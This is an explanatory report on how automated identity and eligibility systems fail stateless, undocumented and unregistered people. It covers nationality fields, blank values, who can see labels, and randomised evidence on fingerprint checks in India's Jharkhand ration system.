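# How automated systems should treat people who fit none of their categories

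## Who these people are and how an automated eligibility check works

Governments and aid agencies use identity and eligibility systems to decide who may vote or receive food, cash or medical care. The identity part keeps records of people and checks that an applicant is the person in a given record. The eligibility part applies a rule to those records, for instance that the applicant must live in the district and earn less than a set amount. In an automated check, software does both jobs, and an official may never look at the case.

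These systems sort people by records and categories. A misfit case is one that those records or categories do not cover, so the system's rules give no sound answer. The clearest examples are stateless people, who lack a nationality, undocumented people, who lack papers, and unregistered people, who lack an entry in a register. People often confuse these terms, which matters for design because each group lacks something different.

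### Nationality, papers and registration

A stateless person is someone whom no state considers its national under the operation of its law. The definition comes from a 1954 United Nations convention, and the World Bank's *Building Statelessness-Sensitive ID Systems* (2026), a guide for officials who design national ID, treats it as part of customary international law. The guide also describes a wider group of people "at risk of statelessness", who have no proof or recognition of any nationality but may well be entitled to one.

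An undocumented person is someone who cannot show the papers a system asks for. In news reports the word usually means "without lawful immigration status", but in this wider sense a citizen who lost her identity card in a flood is also undocumented. A person can be undocumented for one office and not for another.

An unregistered person is someone whose birth or existence is not recorded in any official register. UNICEF's *The Right Start in Life* (2024) describes how a birth is normally registered. A clinic or birth attendant notifies the registrar, an informant declares the birth, and the registrar records it and issues a certificate. The notification alone has no legal value, so a family can wrongly believe the birth is registered. Some countries do not let a single mother, or a mother without a marriage certificate, register her child.

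Stateless people, people without documents and people whose births were never registered are overlapping but distinct groups. Manby (2025), in *Statelessness and digital identity*, a briefing for the consultancy Caribou, points out that stateless people often hold various documents, but none that recognises a nationality. Many people without documents are not stateless and could confirm a nationality with help. A child can have a valid birth certificate but no nationality if the country of birth passes nationality only through parents and the parents have none. Many adults whose births were never registered have since obtained a national ID card by another route.

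Manby notes that most stateless people have always lived in the country where they were born, although that country may treat them as irregular migrants. Very few countries have a procedure for determining that someone is stateless, so hardly any stateless people can produce a document that confirms it.

Whether a person is stateless is a "mixed question of fact and law", a phrase Manby takes from UN guidance. An official has to establish where and when the person was born, who the parents were and where the person has lived, then apply the nationality law of every state that might be relevant, and then ask whether the person can prove those facts to the authorities' satisfaction. For many people nobody has ever done this, so the correct entry in their nationality field is "not yet determined", rather than a country or "none".

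### How many people, and how good the counts are

*Global Trends* (2026), the latest yearly statistical report from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, gives a total of 4.5 million stateless people at the end of 2025, 3 per cent more than a year earlier. Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar, make up 41 per cent of the total, and about seven in ten of all reported stateless people live in four countries: Bangladesh, Côte d'Ivoire, Thailand and Myanmar.

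This concentration probably partly reflects where people have been counted. Only 100 countries supplied data, and some countries with a known stateless population report nothing, so UNHCR thinks the real number is likely to be much higher. The increases in Bangladesh and Malaysia mostly reflect better enrolment and registration, including of people who had arrived in earlier years. A smaller error inflates the count, because UNHCR includes people of "undetermined nationality", some of whom will turn out to be nationals of a state. These are people who lack proof of nationality and have links to more than one state, or whose country of residence regards them as potential nationals of another.

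Far more people lack official identification. The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset 2021* put the number at just under 850 million. The Bank's newer *Global progress in identification*, which draws on survey data released in 2025, puts it at a little over 800 million, or one person in ten. More than half of them are children whose births nobody has registered.

Totals like the 2021 figure are rough estimates. For children, the World Bank took the share of under-fives with a registered birth and applied it to everyone below a cut-off age, typically between 15 and 18, so its estimates for teenagers rely on data about children under five. For adults in 129 countries, it used a survey that asked people whether they had the national ID. Elsewhere it used ID agencies' figures, voter rolls or birth registration rates. In 93 countries the birth registration data were more than five years old. Counting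 certificates as well as registrations would have added roughly 150 million people to the total. The Bank also warned against reading its 2018 and 2021 estimates as a time series, because part of the drop from about a billion came from changes of method. The latest fall calls for some of the same caution.

A more serious gap for this report concerns migrants, refugees and stateless people. The World Bank (2018) acknowledged that an earlier edition of the dataset could not show how many of them lacked ID. The 2021 edition still leaves out documents that countries issue to non-nationals through separate systems and, according to that edition, surveys may also miss remote places and conflict zones. The best-known figure on people without ID is therefore least informative about the people ID systems have the most trouble classifying.

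UNICEF counts 150 million children under five whose births are unregistered, 90 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Another 55 million have no birth certificate, although their carers say the births were registered. Much of this data comes from household surveys, and carers may mistake a vaccination card for a birth certificate or think that telling the village chief was enough to register the birth. The World Bank cites research in Tanzania in which nearly half of 2,500 women interviewed after giving birth in hospital thought the notification form was the certificate. UNICEF's count also leaves out unregistered people aged five or older.

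These numbers suggest that most people without papers are citizens of some state. Even if the true number of stateless people were ten times the reported one and none of them had any official ID, they would make up only about 6 per cent of the 800 million. This is a rough bound, because the larger figure covers stateless people poorly, but the reasons people give for lacking ID also suggest that most are citizens. In the Bank's 2021 survey, missing documents, distance to the office and cost were each mentioned by between 36 and 40 per cent of adults without ID. Distance and cost keep poor citizens from getting ID as effectively as they do foreigners. Missing documents are harder to interpret, since they can result from a nationality problem.

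A programme that refuses everyone who cannot prove their nationality will therefore, in most places, mainly refuse the country's own nationals. It will also refuse some stateless people, and a missing document does not distinguish the two groups.

### The stages of a check

Take a food aid programme that supports poor households in one district, and a man who has an ordinary national ID card.

His dealings with the system begin at enrolment, which creates his record. The programme may enrol people itself, for its own purposes only, which specialists call functional identification. Or it may rely on a foundational system, such as a national ID register, which covers the general population and supports many services. According to the World Bank's *Global Dataset*, nearly every national system records name, date of birth and sex, and at least 152 also take biometrics, usually fingerprints and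 a facial photograph. At least 90 of 175 countries require a birth certificate from everyone who enrols, while at least 60 offer an alternative to people without the usual papers. Most national registers also record legal status, as Manby notes, so in those countries a clerk must form a view on the applicant's nationality to finish an enrolment.

Authentication happens later, each time the man collects his ration. The system uses a card, code, fingerprint or face scan to check that he is the person in the record.

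Next the software looks him up in other databases. It might take his earnings from the tax office and his household from the population register, and check that he is not listed in a register of deaths. If all the databases hold the same ID number for him, this is a simple lookup. If not, the software has to compare names and dates of birth to determine whether two records are similar enough to belong to the same man.

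With the data in hand, the software evaluates the eligibility rule. Written out, it could be:

(national OR lawful resident) AND lives in the district AND income below the limit

Each term needs a value. When one is missing, strict logic sometimes still gives an answer. For example, "unknown OR true" is true, so a man with a residence permit qualifies whatever his nationality. But "unknown AND true" is unknown, so programmers have to choose how the system treats it, and they often do so without noticing. A standard database query for everyone who meets a condition returns only the rows where the condition is definitely true, so a blank has the same effect as a no.

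In the last step, the system grants the ration, refuses it, or holds the case for someone to look at. A default-deny design refuses whenever the system cannot confirm that the person is entitled, and a default-permissive design grants unless the system finds a reason to refuse. A grant still has to reach the person through a shop, a bank account or a phone.

Each stage uses the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can be treated as fact much later. The World Bank warns that linked databases and automated eligibility checks "can silently entrench these gaps". People working at the last stage may not know that the gap began when a clerk could not save a form.

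### Three ways to fail, and a refusal that is not a failure

Misfit cases come from three different failures, which call for different repairs.

Some people have no record because they never enrolled, or tried to and could not, so every later lookup returns nothing. The solution is to create a record from whatever evidence is available.

Sometimes a person has a record, but the check fails to match her to it. The fingerprint reader may reject her fingerprint, two offices may have spelled her name differently, or a clerk may have guessed her year of birth. The remedy is to correct the data, make the matching less strict, or confirm her identity another way.

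The remaining failure is that the facts fit no category. Tucker, in *Statelessness Studies in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of online forms that ask for nationality but have no entry for "stateless" in the drop-down menu. Tucker attributes this to designers who assume that everyone has a citizenship, or who copy a list of nationalities from elsewhere, and adds that the omission persists when a company resells the software for other uses. More careful data entry would not help, because the accurate answer is not on the list. A designer can add a catch-all category such as "other" or "unknown", but this doesn't solve the problem unless the eligibility rule handles that category sensibly.

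All of these cases differ from that of a person who fits a category that the law excludes. At least 94 countries let non-nationals register in their main ID system. In a country that does not, a foreign engineer with a valid passport and visa will be refused a national ID card even though none of her records are missing or wrong. The system has classified her correctly and applied the law. She may have a good argument that the law is unfair, but that is a matter for a legislature or a court, and better software would not resolve it.

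It can be hard to tell from outside whether the law excludes a person or she just can't prove that she qualifies. When a state treats a person who has lived there since birth as an irregular migrant because she cannot prove the facts that would make her a national, her file shows a lawful refusal of a foreigner, even though the actual problem was missing evidence. Anyone judging a system has to ask how a person came to be in the excluded category, as well as whether the law excludes that category.

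The same distinction determines what counts as a mistake. An exclusion error is refusing someone who is entitled, and an inclusion error is approving someone who is not. Entitlement here means entitlement under the law, whatever the database contains, so refusing the engineer is neither kind of error, while refusing a citizen with no papers is an exclusion error even if the software ran as designed. For the same evidence, stricter proof requirements tend to reduce inclusion errors and increase exclusion errors. Exclusion errors are harder to find afterwards, because an inclusion error leaves a payment that an auditor can trace, whereas a clerk may turn someone away at enrolment without leaving any record.

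### An invented applicant

Nasra is invented, but nothing in her situation is unusual. She was born at home in a village near a border, and nobody registered the birth. She has no birth certificate or proof of any nationality, and decades of field work have worn her fingertips nearly smooth. She is poor, has lived in the same district all her life, and applies to the food aid programme described above.

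At enrolment, the clerk asks the applicant for a birth certificate, which she doesn't have. In many countries, her application would end there. Suppose this one accepts a sworn statement from two neighbours instead. The clerk estimates her year of birth and arrives at the nationality field, which is compulsory and lists only countries. The clerk must either give up or pick a country. If the clerk goes by her accent and picks the country across the border, her record will contain a guess that later stages will treat as fact.

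Suppose she gets a record with the field left blank. When she has to authenticate, the scanner cannot get a usable fingerprint, so she cannot prove that she is the person who enrolled a month ago. If someone lets her past that step, the software looks for her in other databases. The civil register has no record of her birth. A clinic has a file on her, but it spells her name differently and gives a year of birth that is off by three years, so the software does not match it to her.

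The eligibility rule then has a yes for residence in the district and for income, and a blank for nationality and lawful residence. The result is "unknown", which a default-deny system turns into a refusal. Even if she is approved, she might still go without food. If the programme pays by phone, she needs a SIM card, and the World Bank reports that in many developing countries about 41 per cent of adults without ID say they cannot buy a SIM card.

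Whether refusing Nasra is an exclusion error depends on her nationality, which nobody has established. If her mother was a national of the country Nasra lives in, Nasra probably is too, and she is entitled to the food. If the state across the border considers her its national, or if neither state does and she is stateless, her claim depends on whether she has a right to live where she does. Given a blank entry, the software would refuse her in all three cases.

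## Deciding what to record: required fields, blanks and the label "stateless"

The clerk who enrolled Nasra had to pick a country or give up because someone had already decided that every record needs a nationality and that every nationality is a country. Decisions like these make up a data model, which specifies the facts a system stores about each person, the values it accepts for each fact, and which facts are compulsory. A misfit case arises when the data model requires a fact that a person lacks, or can't store one that she has.

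### Names, dates and addresses

Passports have to work for people from everywhere, so their designers have already met many of these problems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the format that border machines read. ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021) divides a name into a primary part, usually the surname, and a secondary part. If a name does not split in two, all of it goes into the primary field. Many application forms instead require both a first name and a surname, so someone with a single name cannot fill them in truthfully. If one clerk types the name twice and another puts "unknown" in the second box, the person ends up with different names in two registers.

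Names in non-Latin scripts cause a similar problem. The machine-readable lines of a passport hold only the letters A to Z, digits and a filler character, so issuing offices have to respell Arabic names in Latin letters. ICAO counts 32 Latin spellings of Mohammed, and 256 of one longer name that contains it. It recommends a fixed letter-by-letter conversion, so that each Arabic name has only one Latin form. An aid programme could also keep the name in its original script in an extra field. If it stores only a clerk's spelling, it loses the version that would have settled later doubts.

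ICAO's rules also allow for a birth date that is not fully known. The printed page shows an X for each missing character, and the machine-readable line has the filler `<`. For someone born in 1961 whose month and day of birth are unknown, the machine-readable date is `61<<<<`. Border machines test each date with a check digit. They multiply the six characters by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1, add up the products and keep the remainder after dividing by 10. A filler counts as zero, so an incomplete date can pass the same test as a complete one. For `61<<<<`, the sum is 6×7 + 1×3 = 45 and the check digit is 5.

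A form that requires a full birth date encourages clerks to enter 1 January when they don't know the exact date. Nobody can then distinguish an invented 1 January from a real one, and if the register contains many of them, the birth date no longer helps to tell apart two people with the same name.

Herders and people in informal settlements often have no street address. The food aid programme's eligibility rule needs only their district, so making the street address a required field would exclude them over information the rule doesn't use.

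### The nationality field

The nationality field in a passport's machine-readable lines holds one three-letter code. A register that copies this design has no room for a second nationality. If a woman is a national of both the country she lives in and a neighboring country, and her record shows only the neighboring country, the software will treat her as a foreigner.

The field's meaning can also vary between countries. Uruguayan law separates nationality from citizenship, and Uruguay has issued naturalised citizens passports that give their country of birth or an earlier nationality in this field, according to *Flimsy TAG4 Uruguay*, a paper on the country's long-running talks with the aviation agency. Software that treats the field as citizenship would wrongly record these passport holders as foreign citizens.

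Travel documents have codes for people without a nationality. XXA means a stateless person as the 1954 convention defines one. XXB means a refugee under the 1951 Refugee Convention and its 1967 protocol, XXC any other refugee, and XXX a person of unspecified nationality. Some people fit two of these codes, since a refugee can also be stateless, but the field holds only one value.

Software developers often miss these codes because they start from ISO 3166, the international list of country codes. In *Use ICAO codes for nationality and issuer country?*, a discussion about an online identity standard, one participant says the ISO list seemed the natural choice at first, but then they noticed that the passport codes extend it with entries for UN travel documents and stateless people. The passport codes also add Kosovo and several kinds of British status short of full citizenship. A drop-down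 menu built only from the ISO list lacks all these entries.

### What disappears into "other"

Designers who realise that a list is too short usually add "other" at the bottom. Catch-alls like this are residual categories, a term Star and Bowker (2007) use in *Enacting silence* for categories that a classification system has no formal way to represent.

Official statistics contain many residual codes. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) lists examples such as "refused to answer", "not stated", "don't know" and "not elsewhere specified", and points out that each can cover many different cases. One person refuses a question because she is afraid, and another because he doubts his answer will stay confidential. An answer recorded as "incoherent" may come from someone with dementia or from someone who speaks a minority language. Anyone who later sees only the code cannot tell these people apart.

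Statisticians often give a group its own category only if it has enough members. The standard list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand has 77 categories labelled "not elsewhere classified", for jobs that too few people do. Star notes that this rule makes "prime minister" a residual occupation, and that a similar rule would hide a rare case of bubonic plague. Stateless people are few in most countries, so a designer who follows this rule may never add a category for them, even when much depends on having one.

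Star's main example of the harm comes from the early years of AIDS, when doctors associated the disease with gay men. Patients who had caught it from blood transfusions or through work in health care remained unexplained cases outside the main category for several years, even though their illness was evidence that the disease spread through blood.

In the food aid programme, the people recorded as "nationality: other" might include a recognised stateless person, a man whose papers burned, a refugee who would rather not name her country, and a woman whose clerk was in a hurry. The stateless person may have specific legal rights. The man needs replacement papers, the refugee needs to know who will see her answer, and the other woman needs more time with a clerk. An official who sees only the code cannot tell which help each person needs.

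Adding categories does not remove the difficulty entirely. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) says that each category unavoidably favours one point of view and silences another, and calls the choice "not bad, but dangerous". Some people also have good reason to prefer a vague category. The refugee in the example may be safer under "other" than under a code that states her situation exactly.

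### How a blank becomes "not a citizen"

Leaving the field empty avoids a false entry, but the result then depends on how the software handles the gap. Many programs rely on the closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false if the database neither contains nor implies it. This is sensible for an airline timetable, which lists all the airline's flights, so if no Tuesday flight to Nairobi appears, there isn't one. It is a bad assumption for a register of people, because nobody has recorded every true fact about them. The open-world assumption instead treats a missing statement as unknown.

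Suppose the register lists three people: a man whose nationality is recorded as HOME (the country running the programme), an engineer with a foreign nationality, and Nasra, whose nationality field is blank. A programmer wants a list of citizens and a list of non-citizens.

Standard database queries skip blanks, so a search for nationalities equal to HOME leaves Nasra out, and so does a search for nationalities other than HOME. But in many general-purpose languages, such as Python, a blank counts as not equal to HOME, so the program puts her on the list of non-citizens with the engineer.

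Suppose the program stores its result in a new column as "citizen: no", and the programme sends that column to another office without the original field. The second office's software looks for a residence permit, because non-citizens need one. It finds none and marks Nasra "no lawful status". Nobody has entered anything false, but two gaps in the data have led to a claim that she is in the country unlawfully.

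Separate values prevent this, provided that the software keeps them separate at every step.

| Value in the nationality field | What it means | Is she a national? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | An authority has found that no state considers her its national | No | Test for lawful residence, including any status the law gives stateless people |
| Unknown | Someone looked into it and could not establish the answer | Unknown | Send the case to the authority that decides nationality |
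| Not yet checked | Nobody has looked into it | Unknown | Ask for evidence and begin the check |

If Nasra's citizenship is recorded as "none", she does not meet the citizenship part of the rule, and the software checks residence next. She gets the food if the country gives stateless people a right to live there and she has that status. If her citizenship is recorded as "unknown" or "not yet checked", the software can keep her case open instead of listing her as a foreigner. Recording those two separately also saves effort, because there is little point in asking her again for papers an official has already failed to find.

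The World Bank's 2026 guide recommends letting people enrol without proof of nationality and making the nationality field optional, with the value "not collected/unknown". But that single value combines people who were never asked with people whose nationality nobody could establish. For birth registration, the guide recommends leaving unverified details about a parent blank rather than leaving the child unregistered, which is sensible as long as no program later reads the blank as "no parent".

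The World Bank warns that officials who decide a person's nationality while issuing a credential, sometimes at birth, may lack the training or legal authority to do so. They may mark a child as foreign because she belongs to a minority or has one foreign parent, even where neither fact affects nationality under the law. If the record shows who made the entry, when and on what evidence, a later official can at least tell a formal determination of statelessness from a clerk's guess.

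### Who should see the label

Once a system can record someone as "stateless", its designers have to decide who will see that label. They can print it on the credential (the card or digital document that a person shows to others), keep it only in the database, or leave nationality out. The World Bank's advice depends on how the country treats stateless people.

The guide's best evidence for recording statelessness comes from Norway. The population register gives every resident a citizenship code, with separate codes for "stateless" and "unknown citizenship". At the start of 2024 it held 1,626 stateless people and 55 of unknown citizenship, out of 5.5 million residents. Stateless people may apply for citizenship after three years of legal residence. Half have become citizens after three and a half years, and 95 per cent within seven and a half. If Norway pooled the two groups, officials could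 not see from the register who could apply after three years. However, the benefit comes from the law, and the code only helps officials apply it. These times are also counted from the start of legal residence, so they leave out stateless people who have no right to live in Norway.

Rwanda's system also covers stateless people explicitly. A 2023 law makes them eligible for the new digital ID, creates a dedicated registry for them and accepts testimony where they have no documents. The ID does not confer nationality, but a 2021 law lets stateless residents apply for nationality. When the guide came out in May 2026, Rwanda expected the system to be fully operational the following month, so the case does not yet show how well the law works in practice. A dedicated registry is also a list of stateless people, which would be dangerous under a government hostile to them.

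The Philippines offers a single national ID to all residents, including stateless people. One route requires a visa valid for at least six months, which is little help to someone who was born in the country and has never had a passport. The World Bank calls the inclusion of stateless people "transformative" but doesn't say how many have enrolled.

A visible label can help where stateless people have specific rights, because the holder can prove her status by showing her card. The guide discusses this option for countries that have joined the 1954 convention, particularly those with laws that protect stateless people. Elsewhere, the label exposes her as stateless to every landlord, employer and police officer who handles the card. A different card colour or a pattern in the ID number can have the same effect.

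If the label is kept in the back end, the landlord can't see it but the state still can. The World Bank's guide recommends storing it there only if doing so clearly benefits the person and access is strictly limited. If recording it carries a credible risk of harm, the guide recommends a neutral credential and no explicit record of statelessness. Officials would then use a separate database to check entitlements reserved for citizens, such as voting. This moves the problem to that database, since citizenship databases wrongly flag some citizens.

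A neutral card may not stay neutral either. India's Aadhaar, a biometric ID, was originally meant to register residents regardless of nationality. Manby concludes from it that once registration entitles people to benefits, it soon becomes a proxy for citizenship. Making the nationality field optional can also single people out, because if nearly every citizen fills it in, a blank marks out everyone else. Leaving the question off the form for everybody avoids this.

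A government can count stateless people without putting a label in each person's ID record. This answers the main argument against leaving the label off, which is that a government cannot plan for people it does not count. In 2019 Kenya's government, the World Bank and UNHCR surveyed the Shona, then a stateless community, and found that 53 per cent lived below the national poverty line, against 36 per cent of all Kenyans. The Bank credits the survey with helping to bring about legal recognition, and 1,670 Shona became citizens after a decision in 2021. The share with a bank account rose from 9 per cent in 2019 to 35 per cent in 2024. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of this rise would have happened anyway, but people without citizenship papers often have trouble opening an account.

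### When the record itself does harm

All of these designs assume that a person is better off with some kind of record. But Manby argues that people whose nationality a state denies or questions may be worse off if they are included in a new register. An official entry of "non-citizen" can count against someone who later claims to be a citizen.

Many Rohingya have refused Myanmar's National Verification Cards because, to them, accepting one meant conceding that they were not already citizens. The Rohingya have lived in Myanmar for hundreds of years, but a 1982 law left them off the list of ethnic groups that qualify automatically for full citizenship. The government later offered them the cards as a first step towards having their citizenship examined. More accurate data entry would not have resolved their objection, because they rejected the category itself.

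The label "stateless" can meet the same resistance. The World Bank acknowledges that many stateless people consider themselves nationals of the country they live in. Others hide their situation out of fear or shame. Manby adds that, without a guaranteed route to nationality, "stateless person" may become a permanent second-class status that children could inherit. Latvia is a partial example. Its 1994 citizenship law left hundreds of thousands of ethnic Russians without a nationality, but Latvia has since naturalised many of them and now gives children born to "non-citizens" Latvian nationality at birth.

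Records can also reach people who will use them against the person they describe. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that data UNHCR had collected from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh went to the Bangladeshi government, which passed it to Myanmar to check who might return. According to Human Rights Watch, the refugees had not given informed consent. UNHCR said its staff had asked for permission.

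Data from public services can also reach immigration enforcement. In Britain, under an agreement that took effect in 2017, NHS Digital gave the Home Office patients' addresses to help it trace suspected immigration offenders. The government restricted the practice in 2018 after doctors and MPs objected. The World Bank says that stateless people's fears about data include detention and deportation. A mother with these fears may not enrol her child, so the record can do harm even if no one misuses it. Enrolment can also reveal that someone has been using another person's documents. The guide recommends leniency in such cases, since prosecution would punish people for having been excluded.

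Defenders of registration reply that good safeguards can deal with much of this. One is data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only what a task needs. The food aid programme could store "residence condition met", with the date and the method of checking, and discard the papers that Nasra showed. But if someone later challenges the decision, the evidence will be gone. Digital wallets apply the same idea to credentials, letting a person prove her age, for instance, without showing her nationality. Manby sees promise in them but notes that most require a smartphone and that some may be open only to people whose legal status a government already recognises. In a Red Cross pilot in Kenya, people without a smartphone could withdraw cash with a printed QR code. A wallet also limits only what the shop or clinic sees, and the issuing authority still keeps its file.

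The other safeguard is a legal barrier to sharing. Under the principle of purpose specification, an authority may use data only for the purpose it stated when collecting them, or for compatible ones. That would bar an immigration office from searching a food register. But some countries have no data protection law, and in others a later government can change the law while the old records remain. The British restriction came only after the Home Office had received the addresses. Legal barriers are therefore most useful against careless or unauthorised sharing. Where the state itself is the likely threat, it is safer not to collect the nationality data, even though this makes it harder for people to claim rights that depend on their status.

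### The Dominican Republic: exclusion as policy

In some cases the exclusion is deliberate, not a result of the database's design. Like most countries in the Americas, the Dominican Republic grants nationality to people born on its territory, but officials often denied citizenship papers to children of Haitian migrants or of Haitian descent. In 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled that irregular Haitian migrants had been "in transit", so their children fell under an exception to the birthright rule. The court applied this to births as far back as 1929, and the World Bank estimates that the ruling in effect stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship.

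Some of these people were already recorded as citizens in the official records, and the court changed the legal meaning of the facts behind those entries. So a register with separate values for "none", "unknown" and "not yet checked" would not have protected them. Good records of parentage would have made the ruling easier to carry out, because officials could have searched them for the children of irregular migrants.

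The remedy had to come from the legislature. In 2014 Congress passed a law that restored nationality to some people whom the state had previously registered as citizens, and created an application process for others. The law has been applied unevenly, and many people who have lived in the country all their lives still have no citizenship papers. Even so, it made old registrations valuable again, since having one could spare a person from applying as someone who had never been registered.

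## Verifying identity with fingerprints and faces: evidence from welfare programmes

A complete record does not help Nasra if the scanner at the ration shop cannot match her to it. Many programmes check fingerprints or faces because other people can borrow or steal a card and some recipients cannot read or remember a code. The strongest evidence on who loses out comes from India, where two state governments introduced such checks area by area, in an order set by lottery, so researchers could compare areas that had the checks with areas that did not have them yet.

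### How a match works and how it fails

At enrolment, a scanner takes an image of a finger, and software reduces the image to a template, usually a list of the points where a ridge ends or splits. For a face, the software turns a photograph into a long list of numbers. If the image is too poor to yield a usable template, this is called a failure to enrol. Old age and manual work wear down the ridges, so fingerprint scanners work least well for old people and labourers.

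At each later visit, the software makes a new template and scores how similar it is to the stored one. Two scans of the same finger are never identical, because the finger may be dry or dirty, or land at a different angle. The designers therefore choose a match threshold, the lowest score that counts as the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system accepts the wrong person, but increases false non-matches, in which it rejects the right one.

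Suppose, using invented figures, that at a low threshold the software accepts one impostor in 10,000 and rejects 2 per cent of genuine recipients, while at a high threshold it accepts one impostor in a million and rejects 6 per cent. In a ration shop, the higher threshold prevents very little additional fraud, because an impostor with a one in 10,000 chance of success is unlikely to try. But it turns away another four genuine recipients in every hundred.

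Enrolment may need a stricter setting because, to stop people enrolling twice, the software compares each newcomer with everyone already in the register. With 50 million records and a false match rate of one in a million, each newcomer would match 50 strangers on average. Large registers therefore tend to use prints from several fingers, and sometimes iris scans as well. A false match at this stage can keep someone out of the register, because the software reports that they are already in it.

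Error rates for matching can also leave out the people with the worst fingerprints, because they may fail to enrol. If 20 people in 1,000 fail to enrol and the software wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the other 980 on the first try, its false non-match rate is 2 per cent. But about 40 of the original 1,000, or 4 per cent, could not be verified on that try.

### Why trying again does not help everyone

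Shops usually let people scan again after a failure. If 6 per cent of scans fail by chance, independently of earlier attempts, then 0.06 × 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.02 per cent of people, will fail three times in a row. That is 216 people in a million.

The same 6 per cent can arise in another way. Suppose 5 per cent of people have fingers so worn that they fail every time, and everyone else fails 1 per cent of the time. On the first try, 50,000 people with worn fingers and 9,500 others fail, or about 6 per cent in total. After three tries, all 50,000 people with worn fingers are still failing, but only about one of the others is. The people with worn fingers will fail again next month, whereas random failures affect different people each time. A programme cannot distinguish these situations from its first-try failure rate alone, so it also has to count the people who never succeed.

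In Rajasthan, retrying let most welfare recipients authenticate, but not all. In *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, a review of a decade of research, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) cite survey data showing that fewer than a quarter of recipients there got through on the first attempt, but about 96 per cent did so within four. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of success, only 68 per cent would have got through by the fourth. Later attempts must have gone better than the first, perhaps because people switched fingers or cleaned the scanner. Of those denied rations because authentication failed, 70 per cent had to come back the next day, sometimes with another family member.

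### What a fingerprint can prevent

India's Public Distribution System provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local shops. The dealers who run these shops have often diverted grain and sold it elsewhere, a loss economists call leakage. In Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, survey estimates put leakage at 80 to 85 per cent of the grain between 2001 and 2008. By early 2017 it had fallen to about 20 per cent in areas that did not yet have fingerprint checks. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi credit the fall to measures such as wider coverage, computerised records and telling people what they were owed. They stress that many of these reforms reduced both leakage and exclusion.

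Fingerprint checks can stop only some kinds of theft. A dealer who invents a customer commits identity fraud, and a fingerprint check makes that harder. But he can still scan a real customer's finger, record a full ration of five kilograms and hand over four. Muralidharan and colleagues call this quantity fraud, and the scan does not prevent it. The scan also does not correct a survey that classed a rich household as poor. In Jharkhand, at most 3 per cent of ration cards were fake, so there was little of the simplest kind of identity fraud to prevent.

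The type of fraud also determines how often a programme needs to check. If the problem is invented recipients, one check when people join, or one every few years, may be enough. Checking at every visit makes more sense if people can collect from any shop in the country, because the system must detect at once whether someone has already collected elsewhere. Being able to collect anywhere helps the tens of millions of Indians who migrate for work, but it is of very little use to a widow who has used the same shop for 30 years.

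### The Jharkhand experiment

In 2016 Jharkhand's government began requiring ration recipients to link their cards to Aadhaar, India's biometric ID, and to scan a finger each time they collected grain. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the effects in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. They arranged with the government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received the scanning machines. The machines went to 87 sub-districts first, and the other 45 served as the comparison group.

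The researchers conducted more than 14,000 interviews with 3,840 households, a sample representing 15.1 million people in 17 of Jharkhand's 24 districts. They compared the answers with official records of how much grain the state had sent out. They needed the records to know how much grain the state supplied, and the interviews to tell whether a fall in spending came from less theft or from fewer people being fed.

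The fingerprint requirement did not change the average value of the food households received or the rate of leakage, which stayed at about 20 per cent. But the share of households that received nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points. The same rise across all 15.1 million people would leave roughly 360,000 more with nothing. Households in these areas also left the shop without food more often.

The losses were concentrated among households that had not linked their ration card to an Aadhaar number. About 23 per cent of recipients had not done so when the requirement began, and the value of the food they received fell by about 10 per cent. Their loss lowers the average across all recipients by only about 2 per cent, so an evaluation based only on averages could easily have missed it. Much of the harm came from a missing link between two records, which better fingerprint scanners would not have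 fixed.

More than 98 per cent of recipients' cards were later linked, which should have reduced this problem. But the state had also been cancelling unlinked cards, which raises the percentage linked without linking anybody. In the ten study districts, officials cancelled 6 per cent of all ration cards between October 2016 and May 2018. The survey found that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, although the government described them as fake. It also found that unlinked cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste families.

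According to Drèze and colleagues, nobody told these families that they had lost their cards, or why. One was the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died on 28 September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

### When fingerprint records decided the next delivery

In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the fingerprint records to calculate how much grain each dealer should receive, a policy known as reconciliation. If a dealer was supposed to distribute 100 kilograms and the machine recorded only 70, the state assumed he still had 30 in stock and sent him 70 the next month.

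Officials applied this retroactively. In areas that had used the machines for 11 months, the average dealer had more than 7,700 kilograms of undistributed grain on paper, about a month's supply. Many dealers had already sold some of it, or it had spoiled, so when the state cut deliveries, they did not have enough left to serve everyone.

In the first month, the value of the rice and wheat the state sent out fell by 31 per cent, and the share of households receiving neither rose by 10 percentage points. Dealers and recipients both complained. The government granted more and more exemptions and suspended the policy within four months, then brought it back in August 2018. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients, or 10 to 13 per cent of the people their sample represented, lost their benefits at some point over the whole period of fingerprint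 checks and reconciliation.

Reconciliation also removed a dealer's informal way to override a failed scan. Drèze and colleagues give the example of a widow whose fingerprints the machine cannot read. Before reconciliation, the dealer could give her rice anyway, because the state refilled his stock whatever the machine recorded. Afterwards, any rice he gave her without a scan came out of his next delivery.

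They also observed that some dealers told customers a scan had failed when it had worked, which customers have no way to check. A machine that often fails gives a dishonest dealer a believable excuse to send people away.

### What the experiment showed about leakage

In September 2020, Drèze and colleagues published a critique of how the economists had presented their results. They agreed that the fingerprint requirement alone had caused "pain without gain", as they had concluded from their own smaller survey in 2017. But they objected to public statements that mentioned experimental evidence alongside the claim that leakage had fallen. There was no such fall in the randomised part of the study, and any fall came during reconciliation, which the state introduced everywhere at once.

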